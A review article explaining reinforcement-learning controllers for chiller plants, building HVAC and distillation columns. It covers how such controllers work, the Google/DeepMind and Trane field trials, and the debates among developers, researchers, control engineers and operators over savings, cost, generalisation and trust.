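# Reinforcement-learning controllers for cooling, building and process plants: reliability, transfer between sites and operator trust

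## How cooling and chemical plants are controlled, and what a learned controller changes

Large buildings, data centres and chemical works depend on machinery that moves heat and uses a great deal of energy. Computers already run most of this machinery, following rules that engineers wrote in advance. Reinforcement learning (RL) derives the rules from data instead. A program learns which actions led to good results and repeats them. Over the past decade, researchers and a few companies have tried RL on chiller plants, building heating and ventilation, and some chemical processes, mostly hoping to cut energy use.

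In a large plant, an RL controller usually sets targets for older, simpler controllers to hold, and seldom moves a valve or fan directly. The possible savings from better targets depend on how the plant works.

### Heat through a chiller plant

People, computers, lights and sunshine warm the air in a building. Fans blow that air across coils full of cold water, which cools the air and warms the water. Pumps carry this chilled water round a closed loop to the chiller, a large refrigeration machine. Inside the chiller, a refrigerant evaporates and takes heat out of the chilled water. A motor-driven compressor raises the vapour's pressure and temperature, and the vapour then condenses, giving up its heat to a second loop, the condenser water. This loop runs to a cooling tower, often on the roof, where fans pull outside air through falling water. Some of the water evaporates, and the rest cools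 and goes back to the chiller.

Evaporation cannot cool the condenser water below the outdoor wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. It depends on both air temperature and humidity. Above that limit, colder condenser water saves compressor power, but the tower fans must run faster to produce it.

*Take it to the Limit, Or Just Halfway* (Schwedler, 1998) quantifies the choice for a 1,000-ton chiller (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW of heat removed) with one tower in the climate of Long Beach, California.

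| Load | Tower fans | Water entering the chiller | Chiller power | Fan power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | full speed | 78.0°F (25.6°C) | 455 kW | 64 kW | 519 kW |
| 90% | half speed | 87.0°F (30.6°C) | 530 kW | 9 kW | 539 kW |
| 80% | full speed | 76.0°F (24.4°C) | 389 kW | 64 kW | 453 kW |
| 80% | half speed | 84.5°F (29.2°C) | 444 kW | 9 kW | 453 kW |
| 50% | full speed | 70.0°F (21.1°C) | 230 kW | 64 kW | 294 kW |
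| 50% | half speed | 76.0°F (24.4°C) | 252 kW | 9 kW | 261 kW |

At 90% load, the chiller and fans together use less power with the fans at full speed than at half speed. The two speeds tie at 80% load, and half speed saves 11% at 50%. Schwedler, an engineer at the chiller maker Trane, took these figures from manufacturers' selection software, not a running plant. He compared only two fan speeds and assumed that the outdoor wet-bulb temperature falls with the load. Still, it is fairly clear that no single fan speed is best all year, and that anyone who considers only the chiller's power will always choose the coldest water, which is often the wrong choice.

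A real plant has several of these trade-offs at once. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) found that at one site in mild weather, running two chillers used more power than running one at a load of about 200 tons, but less at 800 tons.

The standard chemical example is the distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. The mixture enters partway up. A heater at the bottom, the reboiler, boils the liquid, and the vapour rises through a stack of trays against liquid trickling down. At each tray, the component that boils more readily tends to move into the vapour and the other into the liquid, so the first concentrates at the top of the column and the second at the bottom. A condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. Some of this liquid leaves as product, and the rest,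 the reflux, runs back down. More boiling and reflux give purer products but use more steam. Operators often make the product purer than the customer requires because missing the specification costs more than the extra steam. A controller that could safely run closer to the specification would save energy. However, columns respond slowly, and a purity measurement may arrive long after the action that affected it.

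### Layers of control

Chiller plants and columns both have layered control. The bottom layer consists of control loops. In each loop, according to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a setpoint, and an actuator such as a valve or motor acts on the difference. In a cooling tower, the loop measures the temperature of the water leaving the tower and speeds up the fans when the water is too warm. Most such loops use a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule, which computes the correction from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) reports that PID remains the most common controller in industry because it is simple, robust and cheap.

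Supervisory control, the layer above, chooses the setpoints and which machines run. In a building, it is part of the building management system (BMS), the computer system that reads the sensors and commands the equipment. A chemical plant has a distributed control system (DCS), in which a supervisory controller sends setpoints to field controllers spread around the site.

Chemical plants and refineries typically have what NIST calls a safety instrumented system, with sensors, logic and final actuators used only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Engineers often keep it independent of the ordinary controls so that a failure in the controls cannot disable it, though some newer designs let the two communicate. Chillers have simpler built-in trips, which stop the machine when, for instance, the water inside is close to freezing. These protections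 limit the harm a bad setpoint can do, but a setpoint that trips the chillers can still cause a data hall to heat up quickly.

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list four ways RL can enter this stack: it can tune an existing PID loop, replace the loop, work jointly with a model-based planner, or generate setpoints and schedules from the supervisory layer. The last option is the least disruptive because the existing loops and trips stay in place beneath it.

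### Rules and models

In most chiller plants, an RL supervisor would replace a sequence of operations, a set of written rules for when machines start and stop and what setpoints they get. Some of the rules set constants. In a Washington, D.C. plant that Huang, Zuo and Sohn (2017) studied in *Improved Cooling Tower Control of Legacy Chiller Plants*, the tower fans held the condenser water at 29.4°C. Other rules follow the weather. Energy Code Ace's *NA7.5.16 Condenser Water Temperature Reset Controls Acceptance* gives the example of a setpoint that stays a fixed 7°F (about 4°C) above the outdoor wet-bulb temperature. An advantage of such rules is that anyone can read them and predict what the plant will do next. But good combinations of setpoints depend on load, weather and the condition of the machines, and nobody can write a rule for every case.

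Model predictive control (MPC) computes setpoints instead of looking them up. In Huang and colleagues' version, a program starts each period with a forecast of the cooling load and wet-bulb temperature. It simulates the chillers and towers at different condenser-water setpoints and picks the setpoint with the lowest combined chiller and fan energy. Huang and colleagues estimated savings of up to 9.67% of annual chiller and tower energy, based on offline simulation with past load and weather. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general form, in which the program plans a sequence of actions within stated limits, carries out the first, takes new measurements and plans again. The drawback of MPC is that somebody has to build a model of each plant and keep it accurate as the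 plant ages.

### What reinforcement learning adds

RL can work without the hand-built model. The clearest worked example is the controller that Luo and colleagues at Google and its sister company DeepMind tested with Trane. Their formulation shows what each term means in a chiller plant.

Every five minutes the controller receives the plant's state, which is 50 sensor readings such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on. It returns an action of 12 numbers, including a water-temperature setpoint between 40 and 52°F (4 and 11°C) for each of three chillers, a setpoint for the cooling towers, and the number of chillers, towers and pumps to run. The reward is the negative of the energy the plant used over those five minutes, so using less energy gives a higher reward.

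The next five minutes are not all that matters. Slowing the tower fans saves power at once, but the condenser water then warms up and the compressor draws more. RL therefore aims at the return, the sum of rewards over time:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action. A value function, usually written Q(s, a), is a learned prediction of the return from taking action a in state s.

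Given a good value function, a policy can simply score many possible actions and take the best. Luo and colleagues did roughly this. At each step, their program generated up to 100,000 candidate actions, and a set of neural networks predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes for each one. They used a fixed window in place of γ, partly because facility managers found it easier to understand. They trained the networks by ordinary curve-fitting on past records, with the readings and setpoints at some moment as inputs and the power the plant then drew as the target.

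A control program can guarantee that its actions stay within limits, but it can't guarantee the same for sensor readings. Luo and colleagues had 59 limits on actions, such as a cap on a chiller's setpoint, which a program can check before it sends a command. They had another 24 limits on sensor readings, such as a maximum water temperature in a shared pipe. These readings depend on weather and load as well as on the action, so the program can only discard actions that it predicts will cause a breach, and a breach may still occur if the prediction is wrong.

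RL and MPC overlap. Mulayim and colleagues observe that some MPC systems learn their models from data, and some RL systems learn a model of the building and then plan with it. In practice, the two differ in how much an engineer works out by hand and how much a program fits to records.

### Where the experience comes from

A simulator allows unlimited trial and error without risk to anyone. But Mulayim and colleagues point out that creating an accurate simulator for every building requires the engineering work that RL was supposed to remove.

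Offline learning is safe and uses recorded data, which most large plants have. But a rule-based controller does the same thing in the same conditions, and if a setpoint never moved, the records contain no evidence of what moving it would do. Luo and colleagues had this problem with their early models, which often predicted energy use from the sensor readings alone, without using the setpoints. Those models still scored well on the recorded data, but they were useless for choosing setpoints.

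Learning on the live plant supplies the missing variety because the controller sometimes tries actions with uncertain results, which is called exploration. Luo and colleagues' system explored about 5% of the time. Learning this way is slow. One plant yields about 300 examples a day at five-minute intervals, while the facility manager expects the new controller to match the old one within a few weeks. A bad experiment also affects real occupants and machines. A common compromise is to learn from records first and refine the result on the plant.

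### Who carries out the action

A finished controller can run with more or less authority. In shadow mode, it receives live data and logs its recommendations, but nobody acts on them. The log shows whether the recommendations look sensible, but not how the plant would have responded to them, so a shadow run cannot demonstrate a saving.

In advisory use, a person carries out the controller's advice. Huang and colleagues designed their MPC system for this because the control systems of older plants are hard to modify, while an operator can always type in a setpoint. An operator cannot do so every few minutes, but that may not matter much for this system, since changing the setpoint less often reduced the saving only slightly in simulations.

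In closed-loop use, the controller changes setpoints directly, without a person approving them. (Control engineers also call any feedback loop "closed", including a thermostat's, whether or not a person approves the setpoints.) Control can still return to the old rules or to a person, which is called the fallback. At Luo and colleagues' sites, the BMS ignored the learned controller until an operator flipped a switch, and the sequence of operations took over again if the controller breached a limit by too much, failed to produce an action, or made someone uneasy.

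### Reliability, generalisation and trust

Whether such a controller is worth having depends on three questions. The first is whether it is reliable, because an owner needs the plant to stay within its limits and the energy saving to last. A controller that saves 10% has still failed if it overheats a data hall once or if energy use returns to its old level after a year. The saving is also hard to measure, because a plant cannot run under two controllers at the same time.

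Generalisation is how well a controller works at other sites, in other seasons and after equipment changes. A controller trained only in spring, for example, has no data from a summer heatwave. Conditions also change within a single plant. Luo and colleagues describe how scale and dirt build up in a chiller's heat exchangers over months or years, reducing efficiency until a cleaning suddenly restores it, and how temperature sensor readings drift, then jump when a technician recalibrates the sensors. Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the conditions a controller learned from and those it later operates in. A developer who reports success at a second site may have reused only the method, with fresh training on the new plant's data, or may have reused the trained policy itself, which would be a much stronger result.

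Operator trust is the willingness of the people responsible for a plant to hand over control. Operators with too little trust may switch off a sound controller at the first odd-looking setpoint and lose its savings, which may come from that very setpoint. Too much trust can lead them to stop checking, so that a failed sensor gives the controller bad data for a week. Ideally, trust would rise and fall with reliability, but operators have to judge reliability from the controller's behavior because they have no rule to read, and they are responsible for whatever goes wrong.

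## Four positions on letting learned controllers run physical plant

Opinions about learned controllers tend to vary by job. Developers and their first customers have watched RL run real plants and want more of it. Researchers who run field trials find the savings attractive but want better measurements and, above all, cost figures. Some control engineers think MPC or better rules would do about as well and be easier to check. Many operators would take a program's advice but don't want it changing setpoints on its own.

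### Developers and adopters

Luo and colleagues argue for using RL on cooling partly because it needs no detailed physics-based model of each building. They think owners of older buildings may struggle to justify the work of making one unless they are replacing major equipment anyway.

They also have examples of settings that the rules missed. In some conditions, their controller made the condenser water colder than the sequence of operations did, and the chillers saved more power than the towers used for the extra cooling. The controller also learned to compensate for some sensor miscalibration. The reported savings of 9% and 13% at two sites are harder to dismiss because the project had tuned the old rules beforehand.

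Engineers still put a lot of their knowledge into the controller. They chose 50 of the 176 available sensor readings. They also listed a few dozen relationships that a sound model should reproduce, such as the waste from running too many chillers at low load, and came to rely mainly on these tests to decide whether to deploy a new model. They set the number of running chillers with hand-written rules instead of leaving it to the neural networks. Chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, and the networks looked only 15 minutes ahead. Luo and colleagues say that no off-the-shelf algorithm worked, and that large-scale use would require much less engineering per site. With RL they did not have to build a physical model, but it is unclear whether the total work was less than MPC would have taken.

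The chemical industry's argument starts instead from control tasks that people still do by hand. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of control systems, describes a distillation column at a plant of ENEOS Materials, a synthetic-rubber company. Neither PID loops nor advanced process control (a group of methods that includes MPC) could handle the column, so experienced staff adjusted the valves by hand. An RL controller took over the job of maintaining liquid levels and product quality while using as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS Materials adopted it after nearly a year of trials.

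Masataka Masutani, who heads production technology at ENEOS Materials, links the project to the retirement of experienced staff across the petrochemical industry. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, attributes the controller's reliability to the process-control knowledge its designers built into the reward. The companies also say that the same controller stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. Their press release does not describe the modifications, so it is hard to tell how severely they tested the controller. The large saving is relative to manual valve control, so it doesn't mean that RL would beat a well-tuned automatic controller elsewhere.

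### Field researchers and the business case

In *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?*, Henze, Kircher and Braun (2024) ask why so few commercial buildings use MPC or RL for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). They have about 90 years of combined experience in the field and wrote partly out of disappointment. To their knowledge, Siemens ended its work on MPC for commercial buildings around 2016, and Johnson Controls dissolved its team around 2019. After a 2023 workshop with companies, laboratories and officials, they conclude that nobody has shown owners a clear business case, or that the case is unattractive, or both.

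One measure an owner might use is the simple payback period:

payback in years = upfront cost ÷ (yearly saving − yearly running cost)

Researchers have concentrated on the yearly saving, which Henze and colleagues put at 15–25% over conventional rules. Henze and colleagues found very few published cost figures, and those were discouraging. A team that ran model predictive control on five floors of an office building concluded that energy savings alone probably could not justify the investment in an ordinary project. Another team spent 10 person-months of engineering on two floors. Vince Cushing, whose company QCoefficient optimises large buildings, said it typically pays the supplier of a building's control system about $60,000 for access, although the work might cost the supplier only $10,000.

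If a controller cut energy bills by 15%, an owner with a $400,000 annual bill would recover the $60,000 access fee in one year, while an owner with a $100,000 bill would need four. These payback times exclude the cost of designing and maintaining the controller.

Maintenance can be a continuing expense. Helia Zandi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory told the workshop that equipment makers in a housing trial sometimes changed their data formats at short notice, and engineers had to adapt the software each time. Savings from control also have a reputation for being fragile. Unlike savings from insulation, they can vanish when a network connection fails or a frustrated operator switches the controller off.

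Henze and colleagues therefore want researchers to spend less time refining algorithms and more on field trials that report labour and maintenance costs. They want neutral third parties to measure the savings, and engineers to repair stuck dampers and clogged filters first, so that savings from the repairs aren't attributed to the new controller. They think companies should look for buildings where installation is cheap, such as mid-sized ones with standard rooftop units, and could sell control together with services such as fault detection.

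In 2024 Henze, Kircher and Braun thought that researchers understood the real-world benefits fairly well. That now looks too confident. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), including all three, judged in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* that 71% of published field trials used methods that could give unreliable estimates, and found that only 13 of 104 papers discussed costs. The group still considers the savings in the more reliable trials potentially attractive. But most of the published trials tested MPC, so the totals overstate the evidence for RL.

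### Control engineers

Several engineers at the 2023 workshop gave arguments for more familiar methods. Filip Jorissen, co-founder of BuilTwins, a Belgian company that sells MPC, said "the main driver of savings is how bad the original control was". David Blum of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported the same from his own trials. If they are right, an owner could get much of what RL saves by fixing the existing control rules.

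Blum gave the example of an office building where his team ran MPC and the facilities engineers then wrote ordinary rules that imitated it by adjusting the supply-air temperature to the weather. Henze and colleagues report that these rules kept much of the saving with far less complexity. Once engineers have seen a strategy in a learned controller, such as the colder condenser water in Luo and colleagues' work, they might likewise be able to write a rule to carry it out. Zandi said that RL and MPC performed similarly in her team's residential work.

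Limits are the other part of the argument. In MPC, an engineer can write "the room must stay at or below 24°C" as a constraint on the plan. Most forms of RL do not readily accept constraints, as Khabbazi and colleagues note, so designers usually subtract a penalty from the reward instead. A simple version is:

r = −E − λ · max(0, T − 24)

Here E is the energy used, T is the room temperature, and λ is the penalty, in energy units, for each degree above the limit. Suppose λ is 1 kWh per degree and cooling the room by one degree takes 2 kWh. The controller then gets a higher reward by letting the room become too warm. An engineer can read λ, but would find it hard to work out from the trained network when the room will overheat.

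In practice the two methods are closer than this. Khabbazi and colleagues found that MPC trials often turned room-temperature limits into penalties too, because a strict limit can leave the program with no permissible plan. Most trials kept strict limits for equipment. Luo and colleagues avoided penalties because they found it very hard to get penalty values from the people who ran the buildings. Their program discards actions that it predicts will breach a limit, so it relies on predictions as MPC does.

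A controller that respects limits can still be hard to explain. Hanmin Cai of Empa, a Swiss federal laboratory, described data-enabled predictive control, which plans directly from recorded inputs and outputs without an explicit model. He said it kept to comfort limits much more reliably than competing methods, but he considered it a black box like RL, which could make faults harder to diagnose.

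The case for simple rules is strongest when a plant has one aim and a flat energy price. Henze and colleagues expect good rules to become much harder to write as buildings add batteries and vehicle chargers and energy prices change by the hour. An optimiser would then have more to offer, though either MPC or RL could fill that role.

### Operators

In *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, Smolaks (2025), an analyst at the data-centre standards body Uptime Institute, describes the common objections. Operators worry about losing control of automated functions, about decisions they cannot inspect, and about who is accountable for the outcome. In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), 71% of respondents would trust a trained AI system to analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms, but only 31% would let one choose setpoints,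 even within fixed ranges. Smolaks thinks AI has proved it can make cooling more efficient, so the reluctance may not come from doubt about the savings.

The cost of an outage may explain more. Donnellan and colleagues found that 71% of operators who estimated the cost of their worst recent outage put it at $100,000 or more. A controller that saves $50,000 a year loses money on average if it raises the yearly chance of a $1 million outage by more than five percentage points. The balance may be worse for the operator personally, since the saving goes to the owner's energy budget while the operator has to explain the outage. This is an inference, because the survey question asked which decisions people would give to AI, not what they stood to gain or lose. It also did not specify the kind of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues suspect that many answers reflect reports about consumer chatbots.

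AI tools may also erode operators' skills, according to Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026). If the fallback is a person, that person has to remember how to run the plant. Masutani cited the loss of experienced staff as part of the background to automation. Both concerns are reasonable, because a controller can cover for retired staff while leaving their successors with less practice.

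Having the controller only advise operators avoids some of these problems. Smolaks expects this to save less than full automation but to build operators' confidence. QCoefficient has tried a middle course in which its program computes setpoints once a day and a building operator screens them before they reach the equipment. Cushing said that this builds trust and makes cybersecurity easier to manage. He also claimed savings of 30% on annual electricity bills across the company's projects, which, if true, would mean that human review need not reduce savings much. James Dice, founder of the consultancy Nexus Labs, called for "painless savings" at the same workshop. Even a few complaints from occupants, or one frustrated operator, can end a project.

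### Where the positions part

The first dispute is over whether the savings are real. Developers point to lower energy use at particular plants. Field researchers accept that some controllers save energy but doubt many of the published figures, because each depends on an estimate of what the plant would otherwise have used.

People also disagree about whether savings carry over to other sites and conditions. Luo and colleagues used the same underlying algorithm at two facilities, and Yokogawa reports that one controller kept working after changes to its plant. Neither result shows that a trained controller can move to a new site. If every site needs months of engineering, each installation will have the same payback problem.

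Whether RL outperforms the alternatives depends partly on how much effort goes into those alternatives. A fair test would tune rule-based control and MPC as carefully as RL, run them all on the same plant, and measure more than energy use. *Lessons Learned from Data-Driven Building Control Experiments*, which draws on trials in places from lecture halls to a hospital surgery centre, also compares methods by data requirements, ease of use, computing burden and robustness.

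Vigilent, which has applied machine learning to cooling since 2008, told Uptime that its product had never caused an outage, and credited fail-safes that restore full cooling. Operators have no independent confirmation of this. According to Data Centre Solutions' *Uptime publishes annual outage analysis report 2026* (2026), failure to follow procedures remains the leading cause of outages from human error. This favours automation, but more automation can also cause different kinds of problems.

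The last dispute is about who should hold authority. Better trials could change operators' minds about the risk, but they cannot establish who is accountable when a controller acts alone.

Many of these views are compatible. RL may have saved energy at Luo and colleagues' two sites even if most published trials are unreliable, and even if a cheaper set of rules could have saved as much. An operator can believe in the saving and still insist on approving each change. Field researchers and control engineers also agree on a good deal. Henze and colleagues, for example, mention rules that imitate MPC as one way to cut the cost of deployment. The views conflict when applied to a particular plant. Developers and control engineers cannot both be right about whether learning adds enough there to pay for itself, and a controller cannot act every five minutes if a person must approve every setpoint.

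## What the trials in cooling plants and data centres did and found

In the best-known claim for learned cooling control, Google announced in July 2016 that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling at a working data centre by 40%. At that stage the software only gave advice, and operators decided whether to follow it. Two years later Google let a new version change settings directly. Neither announcement gave enough detail for an outsider to check the numbers, so the work of Luo and colleagues with Trane shows more clearly how such a controller operates and how well it performs.

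### Google's data centres

Three groups of neural networks produced the 2016 advice, as Evans and Gao explained in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (2016). One group learned from past sensor records to predict the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computers use. The other two predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended change would not push the site past a limit.

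A PUE of 1 would mean that all the energy went to the computers. Evans and Gao equate the 40% cut in cooling energy with a 15% cut in "PUE overhead", the part above 1, so a site with a PUE of 1.20 would go to 1.17. The 15% is easy to misread as a cut in PUE itself. Chauhan, in *AI-Driven Predictive Control for Data Center HVAC Systems*, describes Google's result that way, as a fall from about 1.45 to 1.25. A 15% cut in overhead would take 1.45 only to about 1.38.

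The evidence in the announcement is a graph of one "typical day". PUE drops when the recommendations start and jumps back up when they stop. A change that sharp, within a day and at one site, is decent evidence that the recommendations affected PUE. But Evans and Gao do not say how many days they tested, in what weather, or how they chose the day shown. Short tests can also make a controller look better than it is, because a building that is slowly warming up needs less cooling for a while.

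*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the move from advice to direct control. Operators had learned some new practices from the advice, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but they found the advice too much work to carry out and asked whether the software could do it for them. The new version read thousands of sensors every five minutes, chose settings in the cloud and sent them to the site, where the local control system checked them again before acting. By August 2018 it was running the cooling at several data centres, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

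Google reported a 12% improvement in electricity use per ton of cooling at launch and about 30% nine months later, both compared with the period before the controller took over. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more training data, but there are other possible reasons. Because the comparison is with the past, the gain includes any other improvements engineers made in the meantime. The graph also plots a trailing twelve-month figure, and Gamble and Gao do not explain how it treats the months before launch, so some of the climb may come from the averaging.

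The 40% saving with advice and the 30% saving with direct control don't show that advice saves more, because the 40% comes from one data centre and the 30% is an average over several, with a different baseline. But Google did restrict the autonomous version to a narrower range of settings for safety, and accepted that this would reduce the saving.

Evans and Gao promised a publication explaining the method, but it doesn't seem to have appeared. Luo and colleagues, most of them from Google and DeepMind, still cited the 2018 announcement when they described the data-centre system in 2022. The announcements also leave out the number of sites, the results at each one, the length of the tests and how Google calculated the baseline. Google did publish a paper on a separate controller. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) reports that a program which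 learned its own model could safely regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor after a few hours.

There is some doubt about whether Google's data-centre cooling system used RL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as RL without a public primary source showing that it was more than predictive control. That may be too strict, because Luo and colleagues describe their RL algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres.

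### One decision by the Trane controller

The controller that Luo and colleagues built with Trane had a harder task than its predecessor. It had to coordinate several chillers, and demand for cooling in a commercial building varies with the number of people inside, while a Google data centre needs fairly steady cooling.

The program selects an action every five minutes and has about a minute to do it. It builds a list of candidate actions by raising and lowering the current setpoints, mostly by small amounts with a few large changes, and combining these with different numbers of pumps and towers. A grid with only four values for each continuous setpoint would give about 10 million combinations. Removing those that break a limit on actions leaves around 100,000, and if the list is longer than that, the program removes entries at random.

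The program then feeds each candidate action, which is 12 numbers, and the 50 sensor readings into ten neural networks. Each network predicts the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 readings that have limits will reach in that time. The networks have the same design, but they start from different random weights and are trained on the data in different orders. Their predictions tend to be similar for actions like those in the records and to differ for unfamiliar ones, so the program uses the standard deviation of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty.

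Write μ for the average of the ten predictions and σ for their spread. For a reading with an upper limit, a candidate survives only if

μ(reading) + σ(reading) ≤ limit

From the remaining candidates, the program normally picks the one with the lowest sum of mean predicted power and its standard deviation. It therefore picks a candidate with a more uncertain prediction only if the predicted saving is larger.

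The numbers below are invented. Suppose the water in a shared pipe must not exceed 7.0°C and the program has only four candidates to choose from.

| Candidate | Chiller setpoint | Tower setpoint | Predicted power | Predicted warmest water | Water plus spread | Power plus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5°C | 24°C | 420 ± 4 kW | 6.0 ± 0.2°C | 6.2°C | 424 kW |
| B | 6.5°C | 24°C | 404 ± 5 kW | 6.7 ± 0.2°C | 6.9°C | 409 kW |
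| C | 6.8°C | 23°C | 392 ± 6 kW | 6.9 ± 0.2°C | 7.1°C | removed |
| D | 6.0°C | 19°C | 398 ± 15 kW | 6.4 ± 0.3°C | 6.7°C | 413 kW |

C has the lowest predicted power, and its predicted water temperature is just within the 7.0°C limit. Adding the spread takes the temperature over the limit, so the program removes C. It chooses B over D, although D has lower predicted power, because the networks' predictions for D disagree and the penalty for disagreement puts D behind B. The predictions may disagree because the towers have seldom made such cold water.

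About 5% of the time the program explores. It then subtracts the spread from the predicted power instead of adding it, which favours uncertain candidates that might turn out well. D now scores 383 kW, B 399 kW and A 416 kW. C stays out, since the limits still apply. The program draws one of the three at random, with a probability proportional to exp(−0.01 × score). In this example D has a 39% chance, B 33% and A 28%, so the draw is only mildly tilted towards the promising candidates. (The 0.01 is the value that Luo and colleagues used, but its effect depends on the units of the score.)

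Suppose the program tries D and the plant draws only 385 kW. That result is added to the records used to retrain the networks every day. After the next retraining, the networks should predict less power for actions like D, and their predictions should differ less from one another. The program may then choose D even when it isn't exploring.

This is a fairly simple kind of RL. The networks predict only 15 minutes ahead, so each decision resembles a search with a learned model, much as in MPC. The controller learns by trial through a daily loop in which it acts, records the results and revises the predictions behind its next choices. The loop depends on the networks' predictions differing from one another where they are unreliable. But ten networks trained on the same records can share a mistake, and then the spread is small and the penalty has no effect.

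### Models that ignored the setpoints

The early models, which ignored the setpoints, had a fault of this general kind. A made-up plant shows how that can happen. Say its chillers always made water at 6°C, and it drew 0.5 kW for every ton of cooling load. Two models fit the records equally well:

power = 0.5 × load

power = 0.5 × load − 15 × (setpoint − 6)

The second model includes the fact that warmer water saves power. But because the setpoint was always 6, the extra term was always zero, so training does not favour the second model over the first. If a program uses the first model to choose a setpoint, it gets the same predicted power for every option. A setpoint that changes only with the weather causes nearly the same problem, because a network can predict power from the weather reading without using the setpoint.

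Since accuracy on the records does not distinguish the two models, Luo and colleagues wrote "model unit tests", named after the small checks programmers run on pieces of code. Each test changes one action at a recorded moment, keeps everything else fixed, and measures the change in predicted power. In one test, the engineers moved the chillers' setpoint of 42°F (5.6°C) up and down by half a degree Fahrenheit. In another, they reduced the number of running chillers from two to one. The early models' power predictions did not change at all in such tests.

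To know what the right reaction was, the engineers combined their own knowledge with the records. To estimate the waste from running too many chillers at low load, for example, they picked out the hours with low load and similar conditions. Eventually there were too many tests to inspect one by one, so they combined them into a single score:

score = average of |predicted change − expected change| ÷ typical size of the change

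The average runs over all the recorded moments for one relationship and then over all the relationships. A lower score is better.

To address the fault that the tests had revealed, the engineers first gave the networks fewer inputs. For each prediction, they started with the actions that directly affect it and added only a handful of sensor readings, leaving out any that the network could use in place of an action. They also split each network into branches with separate inputs, because water flow may depend on little besides the flow setpoint, while energy use depends on nearly everything. Accuracy on the recorded data sometimes got worse, but the engineers accepted this to get models that responded to the actions.

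Even then the models failed to learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affects total energy, although these pumps use a lot of power. One remedy was to discard the data collected under Trane's rules and train only on data from days when the learned controller ran the plant. The rules had produced about ten times as much data, but their actions hardly varied.

The tests can only check what engineers already expect, and they change one action at a time. Much of the possible saving comes from combining actions, such as using colder condenser water and running fewer pumps. A model can pass every test and still be wrong about a combination that nobody has tried, so only a trial on the plant could show whether the controller saved energy.

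### The test at two sites

Luo and colleagues tested the controller at a university chiller plant that cools several campus buildings, and at a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller and Trane's sequence of operations ran the plant on alternate days, so both operated in similar weather and covered every day of the week within a fortnight.

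The analysis left out the first two hours after each handover, when the plant might still be in the state the previous controller left it in. It sorted the remaining hours into bins by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the two controllers only within each bin. Otherwise, the learned controller could look better merely because it ran on cooler days. The final figure is an average over the bins, weighted by the hours spent in each.

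Luo and colleagues list the sites in an order that suggests the 9% saving came from the university and the 13% from the commercial building, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* assigns the savings the same way. Sensor readings went outside their limits about as often under the learned controller as under the rule-based one. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the engineers then had to correct those limits.

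Alternating the controllers is a much stronger design than Google's comparison with the past, but three months gives each controller only about 45 days, with the hours spread over many bins. The published account gives no uncertainty range for either saving. At one site the saving also grew during the trial, for which Luo and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: more training data, software fixes, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. If the weather was the main reason, the controller itself was not getting better.

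The saving was largest in cool weather with a low load and smallest in hot weather with a high load, though the controller still beat the rules then. The smaller saving makes sense because the controller has few choices when every chiller and tower must run near full power.

It also makes the 9% and 13% savings hard to convert into an annual figure. Both trials ran between the cold and hot seasons, and a chiller plant usually uses most of its energy in the hot months, when the percentage saving was smaller. The controller may well work all year, as Luo and colleagues expect given the varied weather during the trials.

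Weighting by hours could exaggerate the saving further. Suppose a plant spends 100 hours drawing 200 kW, on which the controller saves 20%, and 100 hours drawing 600 kW, on which it saves 5%. Averaging the two percentages by time gives 12.5%, but the actual saving is 7,000 kWh out of 80,000, or 8.75%. The analysts did not say whether they averaged percentages or kilowatts, so it is unclear whether this affected the published figures.

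The strength of the baseline is just as hard to judge. Trane had retuned its rules, so the controller might have saved more at an ordinary plant. But in the only comparison of condenser-water setpoints that Luo and colleagues show, the rules kept the setpoint constant. A rule that adjusted the setpoint to the weather might have achieved some of the saving from colder water.

Nobody knows which parts of the controller produced the saving either. Researchers normally find out through ablations, removing one component at a time and measuring how much performance drops. On a live plant, each version has to run through a range of weather, and sensors drift and equipment ages in the meantime. Luo and colleagues list eight measures they took to make the controller work, including unit tests and a hand-written rule for the number of chillers. Testing these one by one, at three months each, would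 have taken two years. The 9% and 13% are therefore results for the whole system, including its hand-written rules, and provide little evidence about neural networks as such.

### Later trials in working data centres

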